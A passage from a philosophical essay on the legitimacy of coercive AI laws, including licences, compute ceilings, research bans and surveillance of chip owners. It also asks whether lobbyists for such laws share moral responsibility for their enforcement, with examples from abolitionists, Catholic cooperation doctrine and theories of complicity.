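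Rescue alone doesn't favour the state over Safeguard, though, since any passer-by may take the car. Massimo Renzo offers a reason to have a single authority in *Natural Duties and Political Authority* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians). He is replying to Huemer's lifeboat example, in which everyone already knows that they need to bail. Renzo imagines a boat that isn't sinking but has to reach land, with passengers who can't swim. If they all row as hard as they can without a plan, they get nowhere, so they have to agree on a direction, a way of rowing and turns for resting. There are several decent plans, and sensible people will disagree about which is best, so somebody, whom Renzo calls Bob, has to choose.

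Some AI safety measures, like bailing out a boat, don't require coordination. Nobody needs a regulator to tell them not to release a model that is helping terrorists make a virus. Other measures are more like rowing, because companies have to count operations in the same way, run comparable tests and wait for the same results. Any of several sets of rules would work, but if Northgate follows one and Fairlight another, neither can be confident that the other has stopped. A second authority would make this problem worse, which is a reason for Safeguard not to intervene once the legislature has acted.

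If Bob picks a route that turns out to be too long, Renzo thinks the others should keep rowing, since no authority is infallible. But if Bob tells them to dance for him, they may refuse, because the order has nothing to do with reaching land. Fairlight should therefore accept an honest but mistaken refusal of its licence while it appeals, though it may ignore an official who demands that it hire his nephew.

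Huemer has a good objection to this leeway. We expect large corporations to act unjustly now and then, but we don't say they have a right to do so as long as they aren't too unreasonable. We condemn them and demand that they make amends. Renzo replies that we may do the same to a state while still having some reason to follow its orders, though stronger moral reasons can override it. He also thinks many existing states are too unjust to be legitimate. An advocate who relies on his argument therefore has to address whether the government that will enforce the law is legitimate, as well as the danger the law is meant to prevent.

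### Can coercion rest on a contested forecast?

John Rawls argued that citizens with different religions and philosophies can legitimately coerce one another through political power only when that power follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. On fundamental questions, he thought officials should give public reasons, meaning reasons that other reasonable citizens could accept. A senator gives a public reason if she votes for the licence law because an AI system might kill people, but not if she votes for it because only God may create minds.

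But that second senator is relying on a forecast. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls let citizens appeal to common sense and to the methods and conclusions of science where these are not controversial. Informed people disagree widely about the risk from AI, so conclusions about it are highly controversial. A strict reading of Rawls might rule out any AI law that depends on them.

Some public reason theorists would be even stricter. *Coercion and the Subject Matter of Public Justification* (Boettcher 2017) describes a view on which every qualified citizen must have enough reason to endorse a coercive law, so one citizen's good reason to reject it can defeat it. An engineer who has studied the evidence and thinks the danger is imaginary could then veto the licence law for everyone.

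Boettcher objects that, under this view, government inaction is the default and only the supporters of new laws have to justify themselves. His example is Marxists, who think that leaving labour markets alone allows employers to coerce workers. The objection applies at least as well to AI. If the legislature does nothing, the neighbours face a risk that many of them have good reason to reject, and police will remove them if they try to switch off the machines. The case for leaving Northgate alone also depends on the contested forecast that its run will be safe.

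Boettcher prefers the more Rawlsian test of whether each reasonable citizen has good enough reasons to endorse a decision over its alternatives. The comparison with alternatives helps advocates of AI laws. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could reasonably prefer licences to no rules, and someone who puts it at 0.01% could still accept a reporting duty, since the reports would help show who is right. But a fixed ceiling on computation for everyone, however safe their model, would end most frontier development, and a reasonable sceptic has little reason to prefer that to a licence. So a contested forecast can support measures that gather evidence or gain time, but it is a weak basis for a sweeping or permanent ban.

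Much depends on who counts as reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on legitimacy warns that theories of this kind either define reasonable people very narrowly or leave the state very little it may do. Supporters of a ban could easily cheat by calling every sceptic unreasonable. One solution is to require shared reasons only for the procedure, so that a fair vote justifies the law even if citizens disagree about the forecast. Rawls gives this some support, because he applied public reason mainly to constitutional essentials and basic justice, and a law setting the number of operations that requires a licence looks like ordinary legislation. The drawback is that a majority could then coerce people on the basis of a silly forecast, as long as it respected their constitutional rights.

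### Legitimate laws can be unjust

Suppose the legislature charges $50 million for each licence. Northgate can pay, but a university can't. The fee is unfair if the agency needs only a fraction of that money, but that doesn't mean the marshals must stop enforcing the law. Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate without being just, because legitimacy is a weaker standard. On most of these theories, the university should pay or go without a licence while it campaigns to lower the fee.

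Philip Pettit distinguishes justice from legitimacy differently. He thinks a state is just if the social order it imposes protects everyone from domination, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. Safeguard might therefore enforce perfectly just AI rules without being legitimate.

Serious enough injustice can take away a state's right to enforce a law. Renzo says that no authority can create a duty to beat up an innocent person, just as no contract can. Christiano thinks a legislature loses its authority when it denies some citizens a vote or their basic liberties, because it then rejects the equality that gave it authority. Kant was much more deferential and denied that subjects may ever rebel, but even he insisted on freedom of the pen, a citizen's right to say publicly what the ruler is doing wrong.

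### A ban on publishing research

Suppose a national law goes further than the research ban in MIRI's draft agreement and makes it a crime to publish new training methods that bring superintelligence much closer. A paper on a more efficient algorithm doesn't criticise the government, so Kant's freedom of the pen may not protect it. But most defenders of free speech want to protect scientific as well as political speech.

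T. M. Scanlon argued in a 1972 article on freedom of expression that a state may not silence someone because his arguments might persuade people to do harm. On his view, the state may still stop a misanthropic inventor from handing out a simple recipe for nerve gas made from household ingredients, because the inventor is giving people the means to kill rather than persuading them to do it.

Some AI research could resemble the recipe for nerve gas. If a new method cut the computation needed for a dangerous model a hundredfold, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would shrink to 10²³, and anyone could do it without a licence. But a more efficient training method has many good uses, while nerve gas has almost none. The method's danger also depends on a longer and more disputed series of events. The comparison therefore supports suppressing a few specific results much more strongly than it supports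 closing a whole field.

Suppression may also fail. In 1979, the American government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after others published similar information.

A broad ban would also weaken the democratic case for AI law. Voters have to judge whether the danger is real, and they can't do that well if only the agency's staff may study the most advanced methods. A sceptic might need to publish a forbidden experiment to show that the danger is exaggerated, or a worried engineer might need to do so to show that it is worse than officials admit. On Christiano's view, silencing either would undermine the equality that makes the law binding. A defensible ban would have to be narrow, public and subject to court review, and leave people free to publish safety failures and criticise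 the ban itself.

### Watching chip owners

The monitoring that MIRI's draft requires would limit the privacy of chip owners and researchers. Ripstein points out that followers of Mill tend to treat an illegal search as a harm but not as a loss of freedom. Kant considers it a loss of freedom even if it does no damage. An official who rummages through a professor's office and leaves everything as he found it has still used her things for a purpose she doesn't share. On Kant's view, the official needs public authority for that, which means a law that permits the search and a judge who can refuse it.

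In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the US Supreme Court held that housing inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a home without consent for a routine inspection, but don't need evidence that the particular home is unsafe. Data centre operators have a weaker claim to privacy than people in their homes, so a warrant to inspect every large data centre in a region seems acceptable.

Monitoring should also reveal no more than inspectors need to enforce the law. To check a limit on operations, they can count chips and read power meters. They don't usually need to see what the chips are computing, and looking could expose a hospital's patient records or the names of a newspaper's sources. If they suspect an owner is hiding a forbidden run, they can ask a judge for permission to look further.

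Intelligence gathering on researchers is the hardest part of the plan to defend. An agency that read the messages of everyone with the relevant skills would catch some secret projects, but many of these people would stop writing complaints about the agency because it would read those too. A Kantian would object to searching thousands of people who aren't suspected of anything, and Christiano would object to the effect on debate. Both could accept whistleblower protections and warranted surveillance of a particular suspect.

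### Theories against measures

Each verdict in the table assumes that an elected legislature passed the measure and that courts can review how officials use it. "Clears" means that the theory supports the state's right to enforce the measure, even if the measure is unwise.

| Theory | Reporting duty | Licence | Compute ceiling | Research ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent (Locke) | Depends on consent, which is easiest to show for companies | Depends on consent | Depends on consent | Depends on consent, which few individual researchers have given |
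| Equal freedom (Kant, Ripstein) | Clears | Clears | Depends on whether anyone can tell safe runs from dangerous ones | Refuses if it covers criticism; a narrow ban depends on the danger |
| Democracy (Christiano, Estlund) | Clears | Clears | Clears | Refuses if it stops citizens from debating the law |
| Service (Raz) | Clears if officials can use the reports | Depends on whether companies would decide better alone | Depends on whether rivalry keeps companies from stopping | Depends on whether officials can recognise dangerous ideas |
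| Rescue (Wellman, Renzo) | Clears if the reports help prevent disaster | Depends on the danger and on whether licences reduce it | Depends on grave danger and the failure of milder rules | Depends on strong evidence that publication itself is dangerous |
| Public reason (Rawls) | Clears | Clears if sceptics have reason to prefer it to no rules | Depends on much wider agreement about the risk | Refuses a broad ban while the forecast is contested |

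## Is someone who asks for a coercive law responsible for its enforcement?

Suppose the critics are right about the licence law, and the state wrongs Dana by imprisoning her. The police officer who arrested her took part in that wrong, as did the prosecutor, the judge and the guards. It is harder to say whether Ruth did. She was one of 300 people who lobbied for the law. She wrote two briefing papers and met a dozen legislators, but she has never spoken to a police officer about Dana or anyone else.

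Premise 3 of the argument against advocates says it is wrong to get others to do what one may not do oneself. In its strongest form, it implies that Ruth might as well have locked the cell. (A legitimate legislature's vote might make the imprisonment right after all, but assume for now that it doesn't.)

### The abolitionists who would not vote

In 1838 the American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison and other pacifists met in Boston and gave up electoral politics. They called themselves nonresistants because they believed Christ had forbidden force even against wrongdoers. Their Declaration of Sentiments argued that governments enforce their laws "at the point of the bayonet", so the nonresistants would hold no office that obliged them to compel people with threats of prison or death. Since they could not sit in a legislature themselves, they would not elect anyone to sit there as their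 substitute. They would not even sue a thief, because a court would use force to recover the goods.

Garrison's friend Wendell Phillips, a Boston lawyer, also refused to vote. As the libertarian writer George H. Smith explains in *Anarchism versus Limited Government Abolitionism*, Phillips was not a pacifist and accepted the need for government, but he objected to the US Constitution, which required the return of escaped slaves. Every official swore to support it, so a voter sent someone to take an oath that an abolitionist could not honestly take. "What one does by his agent he does himself," Phillips wrote in an 1845 pamphlet for the American Anti-Slavery Society. The commenter who refused in 2023 to sign letters calling for an AI pause relied on a similar rule.

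Phillips also rejected the excuse that an office might have little to do with slavery. A senator doesn't catch fugitive slaves, but he helps to appoint the marshal who does, and in Phillips's day state legislators chose the senator. By this reasoning, Ruth can't excuse herself by pointing to the officials who stand between her and Dana's imprisonment.

Yet the people who gave up voting went on petitioning. Garrison petitioned, and in the same document in which the nonresistants gave up voting, they promised to petition their governments about universal peace. By the American Anti-Slavery Society's count, abolitionist petitions to Congress had 37,000 signers in 1836 and more than 300,000 at the next Congress. In January 1840 the House of Representatives adopted a standing rule against receiving them.

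The Declaration never argues for this exception, but it lists petitions with lectures and tracts as ways to win people over by preaching. Garrison came closer to giving a reason in his newspaper, The Liberator, in 1856. He agreed with a colleague that a voter acts "as a sovereign" who takes part in the government and sustains it, and does not merely express an opinion. Presumably a petitioner only expresses an opinion. Phillips made a similar point about a prisoner among pirates. If the mate abuses him in a way the pirates' own rules forbid, the prisoner may ask the captain to stop it without accepting that the captain has any right to command.

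If petitioning is innocent and voting is not, Ruth may lobby as much as she likes but may not vote. That would be odd, because her briefing papers probably did more to put Dana in prison than her vote could.

The exception doesn't cover Ruth anyway. The nonresistants petitioned for peace and an end to slavery, so they were asking governments to stop using force. Ruth asks for new force, and people who would not sue a thief could hardly have joined her. The prisoner does ask the captain for force, but that example comes from Phillips, who had no objection to force as such. The nonresistants' petitions are therefore a good precedent for lobbying against a coercive law, but not for lobbying to pass one.

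### Spooner, Smith and Rothbard

Later anarchists remained suspicious of voting, but not on religious grounds. The lawyer Lysander Spooner is often counted among them, though his view was mixed. In *No Treason* (1867–1870), he described a government chosen by secret ballot as a secret band of robbers and murderers. But he also compared the voter to a man forced into a battle, who must kill or be killed. He thought that someone trapped under a government may vote to protect himself, and that doing so doesn't show he consented to be governed. In *Long, Spooner and Spencer on Voting*, Thomas Woods counts Spooner as a supporter of the view that voting is not in itself aggression.

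Smith makes a stricter case in *The Ethics of Voting*, starting from the driver of a getaway car, who shares responsibility for a bank robbery although he never holds a gun. Presidents and legislators likewise rarely arrest anyone themselves. Smith argues that responsibility must extend to people who never touch the victim, because otherwise Hitler and Stalin were not aggressors so long as others carried out their orders. In *Party Dialogue*, Smith (1980) extends this responsibility to voters and concludes that nobody has a moral right to vote, because electing someone gives that person unjust power over others, however kindly he means to use it. Similarly, The Voluntaryist's *Is Voting an Act of Violence?* accuses voters of having "aided and abetted" the police, soldiers and jailers.

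In a later instalment of his essay, Smith (1983) asks why people blamed President Johnson for deaths in Vietnam more than they blamed individual bomber pilots, who were much closer to the killing. He suggests that Johnson was less responsible for each death than the pilot who caused it, but partly responsible for far more deaths. Similarly, if 40 people go to prison under the licence law, Ruth may bear a small share of the responsibility for all 40 imprisonments, while the officer who arrested Dana bears a large share for one.

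But Smith's argument against voting doesn't apply directly to lobbying. He objects to offices, which carry the power to coerce no matter who holds them, and he set aside referendums as needing a different analysis. Ruth suggests a use for power that the legislators already have, without putting anyone in office. She is more like the getaway driver than the voter, because she and the driver each help with one particular act.

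The economist Murray Rothbard, who was just as opposed to the state, disagreed with Smith's side. He imagined slaves on a plantation who could choose every four years between two masters. One tortures everybody, and the other enforces almost no rules and frees a slave each year. The Garrison Center's *Your Vote Is Your Voice … And That’s All It Is* quotes him as saying that voting for the kinder master would not be aggression, and that it would be "idiotic" not to do it. Rothbard (1981), in *Konkin on Libertarian Strategy*, also defends political action as the only realistic way to repeal bad laws. When another libertarian, Robert LeFevre, held that repealing the draft was as immoral as imposing it, Rothbard replied that he would cheer any repeal and did not care about the supposed coercion of people who wanted to keep the draft.

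The assumption here is that jailing Dana wrongs her, so Ruth cannot justify the force by saying that her lobbying is defensive too because it aims to protect people from Dana's model. Rothbard's example of the slave who votes for the kinder master is more useful to a different lobbyist. Suppose the legislature is certain to pass one of two unjust AI laws, one with ten-year sentences and the other with fines. A lobbyist who pushes for the fines is like that slave. Many people who work on AI policy spend much of their time softening bills that others wrote, and premise 3 counts little against that work.

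### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic theologians have long had to advise people who help others sin. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the claim that a servant commits no grave sin if, out of fear, he knowingly lets his master stand on his shoulders to climb through a window and violate a young woman. Alphonsus Liguori gave the standard account of such cases in the following century.

Formal cooperation means sharing the wrongdoer's intention, and it is never permissible. Material cooperation means contributing to the wrong without intending it. It can be permissible if the helper's own act is innocent and she has a serious enough reason for it. The closer her help comes to the wrong, the stronger her reason must be. An electrician who keeps the lights on in Dana's prison cooperates materially and from a distance, so he may keep his job. A guard who turns the key is closer to the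 wrong and needs a stronger reason, even if he dislikes the law.

Ruth is further from the enforcement than the electrician is, but she asked for a law that sends people like Dana to prison. If imprisoning Dana is wrong, Ruth's request looks like formal cooperation, which distance would not excuse.

Formal cooperation requires only that Ruth intend the act that is in fact wrong, not that she want it because it is wrong. Her cooperation is therefore still formal even if she intended justice and thought Dana deserved prison. An honest mistake can make her less to blame, perhaps not to blame at all, without making what she did right.

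The Catholic account would let a lobbyist who prefers fines support some bills that include prison terms. In the encyclical *Evangelium Vitae* (1995), Pope John Paul II wrote that if a legislator can't overturn a permissive abortion law and is known to oppose abortion, he may vote for a bill that limits the harm, because he intends only the limits. On the same grounds, someone who thinks any prison term for AI developers is wrong could support a bill that cuts the maximum from ten years to one.

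### Taking part and making a difference

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally do their part in it, whether or not their part makes any difference. His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved thousands of airmen. The city would have burned just as badly without any one of them. Kutz thinks each was still accountable for the firestorm, because each flew intending to contribute to the raid.

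It isn't obvious what Ruth was taking part in. She and the other 299 lobbyists were working together to get the law passed, but she had no plan in common with the arresting officer, who has never heard of her. Still, it seems too convenient to say that the group's project was only to persuade the legislature and that Dana's arrest was someone else's project. The lobbyists wanted a law that officers would enforce, and would have counted an unenforced one as a failure. So on Kutz's view, Ruth probably shares accountability for Dana's imprisonment. He doesn't think everyone who shares it deserves the same response, though. Dana might reasonably expect Ruth to apologize, and expect a prosecutor who knew the charge was unjust to be dismissed.

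Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin pay more attention to how much each person contributed. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), they judge a helper by how bad the main wrong was, how freely and knowingly she helped, and how much her help contributed to the wrong. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes her complicity worse, but she can be complicit without sharing it. They discuss the aid agencies that fed refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The killers controlled many of the camps and lived off the aid. The agencies knew this and did not want to help the killers, but refugees who had killed nobody would have gone hungry if the agencies had left. Lepora and Goodin think an agency in that position can be complicit in a wrong and still be right to stay.

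Judged this way, Ruth's knowledge and purpose count against her, because she read the penalty clauses and thought them sensible. But her contribution was small and came early, and another lobbyist would probably have written the briefing papers if she hadn't. A colleague who drafted the prison clause and talked a reluctant committee chair into keeping it contributed far more. Someone who signed an open letter in favour of "sensible rules for AI" contributed almost nothing, and may not have known that the rules would include prison.

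Lepora and Goodin treat complicity as a pro tanto wrong. If Ruth's share of the wrong is much smaller than the jailer's, less good is needed to outweigh it, so she might be justified in lobbying for a law that she could not justify enforcing herself. Premise 3 rules that out only if asking for a wrong breaks the same constraint as committing it, and just as seriously. The nonresistants believed something like this, and the Catholic rule on formal cooperation comes close, but most modern philosophers of complicity do not hold this view.

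Saba Bazargan-Forward's *Authority, Cooperation, and Accountability* (2022) contains the theory most favourable to Ruth. He observes that people often divide an action between them, with one deciding what to do and another carrying it out. If you promise to follow my instructions, I have authority over that part of your conduct, and I am partly accountable for what you do under them. This can be true even if you would have done the same thing without me.

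The legislators made Ruth no such promise. She could ask for a clause, but she had no standing to complain if they left it out. When they passed the law, they acted on behalf of the citizens, Dana as much as Ruth, so the theory gives no special reason to treat their act as Ruth's. The result changes if a senator promises to vote however a donor wishes in return for campaign money, because the donor is then making the decision and the senator is carrying it out.

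### The legislators in between

Ruth's most natural defence is that the legislators could have said no. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré describe a principle that both courts and ordinary people use. If someone else's free, deliberate and informed act comes between what I did and the harm, we usually say that person caused the harm and I did not. For example, if I leave a ladder outside and a burglar uses it to break into a house, we say the burglar caused the burglary.

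But a hired killer also acts freely, and we still call the person who paid him a murderer. The principle helps someone who merely gave another person an opportunity to do wrong, but not someone who was trying to get the other person to do it. That is partly why the law has separate rules for accomplices, under which a person can be held responsible for a crime without a finding that she caused it.

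Legislators differ from hired killers, though, because judging requests is part of their job. They are supposed to hear Northgate as well as Ruth and to turn down proposals that would wrong people. Ruth's position is similar to that of a prosecutor who honestly argues that a defendant is guilty. If the jury convicts an innocent man, the prosecutor contributed to the injustice, but through a procedure meant to catch his mistakes. It seems fair to blame him less than if he had locked the man up himself.

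The defence has limits. Southern slaveholders pressed Congress to pass the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, and hardly anyone would say that Congress's freedom to refuse clears them of responsibility for the captures that followed. No decent person could have thought it permissible for a legislature to do what they asked. Ruth can rely on the legislators' judgement only if a decent person could think the law she asks for is permissible. The licence law meets that condition much more plausibly than the Fugitive Slave Act did. The defence would be harder to make for someone who lobbied to imprison students for publishing mathematics.

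### One lobbyist among 300

Ruth might say instead that her lobbying made little difference. Suppose there was a 1-in-1,000 chance that the law passed only because of her. If 40 people wrongly spend an average of three years in prison, that is 120 years in total, and a thousandth of that is about six weeks. Most people would think it serious to cause a stranger six weeks of wrongful imprisonment, so even a small chance of having made the difference can leave Ruth with a lot to answer for.

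If Ruth told her funders that a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting the law passed was worth her salary because the law might save billions of people, she also has to use that 1-in-1,000 chance when she counts the people the law might wrong.

A single voter can use this defence more easily. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a 1-in-60-million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Yet Jason Brennan, whose 2011 book is also called *The Ethics of Voting*, thinks even those odds don't excuse voting badly. He imagines a firing squad of 100 people who are about to shoot an innocent child. Every bullet will hit at the same moment, and any one would kill her. If they invited you to fire too, your shot would make no difference, but you clearly shouldn't join in. Brennan concludes that people should not take part in a collectively harmful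 activity when they could easily stay out of it, so citizens who lack good grounds for thinking that their vote serves the common good should not vote.

Ruth would give up more by staying out than a voter would, since lobbying is her job and she believes lives depend on it. But her job gives her time that most voters don't have to find out whether the law is just. On Brennan's view, she would do wrong if she lobbied for prison terms because her friends did, or because a slogan sounded good. If she studied the question carefully and still got it wrong, she would have a much better excuse than the 101st member of the squad, who can see the child.

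Eric Beerbohm argues in *In Our Name* (2012) that citizens of a democracy share responsibility for the injustices the state commits in their name, because they share in setting the terms on which it coerces people. He doubts that anyone avoids this responsibility by staying out of politics. If he is right, everyone in the country bears a little responsibility for Dana's imprisonment, including people who never heard of the licence law, and for what the police do to protect Northgate if the law fails. Ruth would still have been complicit if she had chosen another career, though it would have changed which of the state's acts she did most to bring about.

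### Hiring an enforcer and inciting a crowd

Ruth used only words, and most people think that arguing for a policy is very different from imposing it. John Stuart Mill strongly defended free speech, but in *On Liberty* he argued that a man who tells an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house that corn dealers starve the poor may deserve punishment, even though a newspaper may print the same claim. Similarly, under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the American government may punish someone for advocating force only if the speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so.

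Lobbying a legislature is clearly on the permitted side of both lines. But these are rules about what the state may punish, and people can do wrong while exercising a right. The slaveholders who pressed for the Fugitive Slave Act also used only words. So the fact that Ruth only spoke is a good reason not to prosecute her, but it doesn't show that she bears no moral responsibility.

Comparing her with two worse people shows what might count in her favour. Suppose one of her friends pays a man $5,000 to break into Northgate's data centre and smash the chips. The man has no view about AI and does it for the money. Another friend shouts to a furious crowd outside the building that the people inside are about to murder their children, and the crowd believes him without checking. Both friends get other people to use force without getting them to judge whether it is right.

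Ruth gave the legislators evidence, and they had months to test it, listen to her opponents and change their minds. Courts could review the law afterwards. If it turns out to be unjust, many people had a chance to notice, and she gave them some of the evidence they needed. That seems to be the moral advantage of lobbying over hiring and incitement, and it is a better defence than the mere fact that she used words.

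Ruth can also lose this advantage. If she invents a test result showing that Northgate's model tried to escape, the legislators' decision is no longer informed in Hart and Honoré's sense, and she bears much of the responsibility for it. If she threatens to spend $5 million to unseat a senator who votes no, she gives him a reason unrelated to whether the law is just, as her friend did with the $5,000. Many ordinary campaign tactics fall between these cases and an honest briefing. An advocate who worries about complicity should probably worry more about such tactics than about whether the law has penalties.

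### Intending the force or only foreseeing it

Many deontologists think it is worse to intend a harm than to cause it as a side effect. Phillips used this distinction to explain why he would trade and pay taxes but not vote. A merchant knows that the government will tax his trade and spend some of the money on wicked things, but he doesn't trade in order to pay taxes. Likewise, the chemist who discovers how to temper steel isn't responsible for every dagger people make with it. But if he sees two men fighting and hands a dagger to the one on top, he is responsible for what happens next.

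Ruth could point out that she never wanted anyone to go to prison. If her plan works perfectly, every company applies for a licence and no one is jailed. Most supporters of enforceable AI laws could truthfully say the same.

But she does want a threat of prison, and the threat works only if officials are ready to carry it out. Gregory Kavka discussed this problem in a 1978 article about nuclear deterrence. A government may sincerely intend to retaliate if attacked, hoping that this intention will prevent the attack. We normally think it wrong to intend to do something wrong, even if the intention depends on a condition that may never be met. Yet if forming such an intention is the only way to prevent a catastrophe, it is hard to say that the government should not form it. Kavka considered this a genuine paradox.

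Ruth's intention is conditional in the same way. She wants officials to jail anyone who keeps breaking the law after fines and seizures have failed. Once Dana keeps breaking it at that point, Ruth can't call the prison sentence a side effect like the tax on the merchant's trade, because she asked for it in that situation. The prison clause is more like the dagger than the steel, since she gave it to the officials for this use.

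Other harms really are side effects. Officers may injure a security guard during a raid, and a jury may convict an engineer who thought the company had a licence. Ruth's plan doesn't need these harms and would go better without them. Phillips mocked a Turkish judge who fined a father $80 after a young man, refused permission to marry the daughter, poisoned himself. The judge reasoned that the young man would not have died if the father had never had a daughter. Holding Ruth responsible for everything that would not have happened without the law would be nearly as silly. But she can foresee that any system of punishment will sometimes punish the wrong people, so she should count those injustices against the law and press for appeals and good defence lawyers.

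In his 1856 remarks in The Liberator, Garrison held voters responsible for whatever the Constitution required, but not for what officials did when they exceeded their lawful powers, as he said President Pierce had in Kansas. On that principle, Ruth is responsible for the fines and prison terms written into the licence law, but not for an inspector who uses his powers to ruin a company run by his ex-wife, unless Ruth had good reason to expect it.

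How much Ruth should have expected depends on what she asked for. A fixed fine for exceeding a published limit gives officials little room to do anything she didn't intend. If she asks for a law that lets an agency head ban whatever he considers dangerous, that law authorises most of what he might do with the power, and she can hardly call the results a usurpation.

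## If the law is legitimate, is the advocate cleared?

A person can be complicit only in something wrong. A locksmith who opens a door for the police isn't an accomplice if the police have a right to go in. So if a legitimate state wrongs nobody when it fines Northgate and imprisons Dana, Ruth hasn't helped with a wrong, however eagerly she lobbied. Many defenders of AI laws would give this answer first, and it works if the state really wrongs nobody. But a state's legitimacy doesn't determine whether the laws it passes are just.

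### A legitimate and just law

Suppose the legislature passed the licence law fairly, the danger justifies it, and Dana's sentence is no longer than she deserves. Then Ruth is like the shopkeeper who calls the police, and Dana has no complaint against her.

Ruth could still have done wrong in other ways. If she invented evidence to get the law passed, she wronged the legislators she deceived, even though the law is just. If she never checked whether the law was fair, she was reckless and lucky, like a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. And if Fairlight is owed compensation for the delay to its harmless weather model, Ruth has a reason to lobby for that compensation, because she lobbied for the law that caused the delay.

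### A legitimate law that is unjust

Suppose the same legislature, after the same fair hearings, sets a ten-year sentence when justice allows at most three years. Ruth argued for ten years because she thought nothing less would deter a rich executive. Dana has served three years, and her guard thinks she should go home.

Estlund (2007), in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War*, discusses a jailer called Jason who is in almost this position. A court has sentenced an embezzler to 20 years for taking $1,000, though anything above five is indefensible, and Jason could easily let him escape after five. Estlund thinks Jason may keep him in prison, and in fact ought to. The sentence wrongs the prisoner, but Jason does no wrong by carrying it out, because it isn't his job to decide the sentence. Estlund makes the same argument about an executioner and about a soldier ordered by his country to fight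 an unjust war.

He thinks orders can excuse someone only if they come from an honest and competent attempt to get the right answer, which he calls the honest mistake standard. He imagines citizens voting to imprison whomever they would like to see in prison. Everyone gets one vote, including the defendant, so the procedure is fair in a way. But nobody is trying to find out who is guilty, so Jason would not be justified in locking up the loser.

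The mistake must also fall within what Estlund calls a range of error. An order has no authority if the punishment is "not even close" to just, or if the verdict is not even close to reasonable on the evidence. Dana's guard could perhaps hold her for ten years, but not for life over a late form. An American soldier in 2003 might have had good reason to think Iraq was no threat. Estlund thinks the soldier still had a duty to fight if American politics met the honest mistake standard and the government's belief that Iraq was a threat was mistaken but not too unreasonable. If the belief was utterly irrational or a pretence, he might have had a duty to refuse.

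Jeff McMahan holds that institutions, even just ones, can't make it permissible to execute someone you know to be innocent. Estlund replies that McMahan must either tell jailers to ignore mistaken verdicts too, or explain why execution is different from imprisonment. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Promises and Following Orders* (2013) argues that police and soldiers who enforce unjust laws can't excuse themselves by saying they swore to obey. Estlund could accept that, because his argument depends on how the state reached its decision, not on any promise.

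In *Fighting Unjust Wars*, Renzo (2025) takes a position between these. An order that a legitimate state gives in good faith creates a real duty to obey, but other duties can outweigh it. If a soldier has good grounds to think the state is mistaken, and is confident enough of it, he may weigh the injustice for himself and should normally refuse to take part in a serious one. If he isn't confident enough, he should obey, though he may later owe his victims an apology or compensation. Renzo also thinks obedience is easier to justify when the victim is subject to the same authority, since a wrongly convicted citizen, for example, may herself have a duty to accept the court's decision. That would apply to Dana, but not to a developer abroad.

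Christopher Kutz thinks the soldier faces a tragic choice and does wrong whether he obeys or not. In *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* (2023), Venezia and Sánchez Brígido object that neither Estlund nor Renzo adequately explains which seriously wrong orders are binding. Their objection matters most in borderline cases like Dana's ten years, which some people would call a mistake and others an outrage.

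In *The Weight of Authority in War*, Estlund (2025) makes a more modest claim than before, arguing only that his view is neither obvious nor absurd. He accepts that authority must have exceptions for very grave wrongs, such as an order that would help bring about the collapse of civilisation. On his view, where authority holds, each wrongful death is still a wrong, but the obedient soldier is not the one who commits it.

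### Can Ruth say that she deferred?

If the guard isn't the one who wrongs Dana, someone else must be. In Estlund's view, the error belongs to the people who made the decision, though they may have an excuse if they did their best. This makes things worse for Ruth, because she was trying to influence those people. The guard can say that others were responsible for deciding whether the sentence was just, but when Ruth asked for ten years, the legislature hadn't yet made a decision for her to defer to.

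Ruth therefore has to defend what she asked for on its merits. If Dana asks her guard why she must stay for ten years, "the court ordered it" may be a good enough answer. But if she asks Ruth, Ruth has to explain why ten years seemed right, and can't just say that the legislature agreed with her.

Her best reply is that citizens are entitled to put a case to a fair process and be wrong. If only people certain of being right could lobby, legislators would hear mostly from fanatics. Estlund's theory also depends on people like her. In his story about the executioner, a prosecutor who believes his own case persuades a jury to convict an innocent man, and Estlund says no one behaved badly. He also thinks a state can't count on its soldiers' obedience unless citizens have argued openly about the war, and he includes protests and demonstrations in that argument.

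This reply seems to clear an honest and careful Ruth of most of the blame, but she still has duties that the guard doesn't have. Suppose new research shows that three-year sentences deter executives just as well. On Estlund's view, the guard may keep the door locked until the law changes. Ruth should go back to the legislators and tell them she was wrong.

A fair hearing also protects her only if her mistake is a reasonable one. If she had asked for life sentences for students who miscounted their operations, she couldn't excuse herself by saying that her opponents had a chance to respond.

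### Money, access and false claims

Estlund lists conditions that would cast doubt on a state's right to its soldiers' obedience, including severe limits on public debate, profound official corruption or deception, and a radical imbalance of power in favour of people eager for war. He accepts that ordinary politics has some of these flaws and can still produce binding decisions. But lobbyists can make the flaws worse, and if the flaws become severe enough as a result, the lobbyists also let down the marshals and guards, who can no longer say that somebody honestly considered whether the law was just.

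Two political networks fought over AI policy in the 2026 American elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The rival network, Public First, gets much of its support from Anthropic and favours tighter rules. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

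Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for that race, out of $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries.

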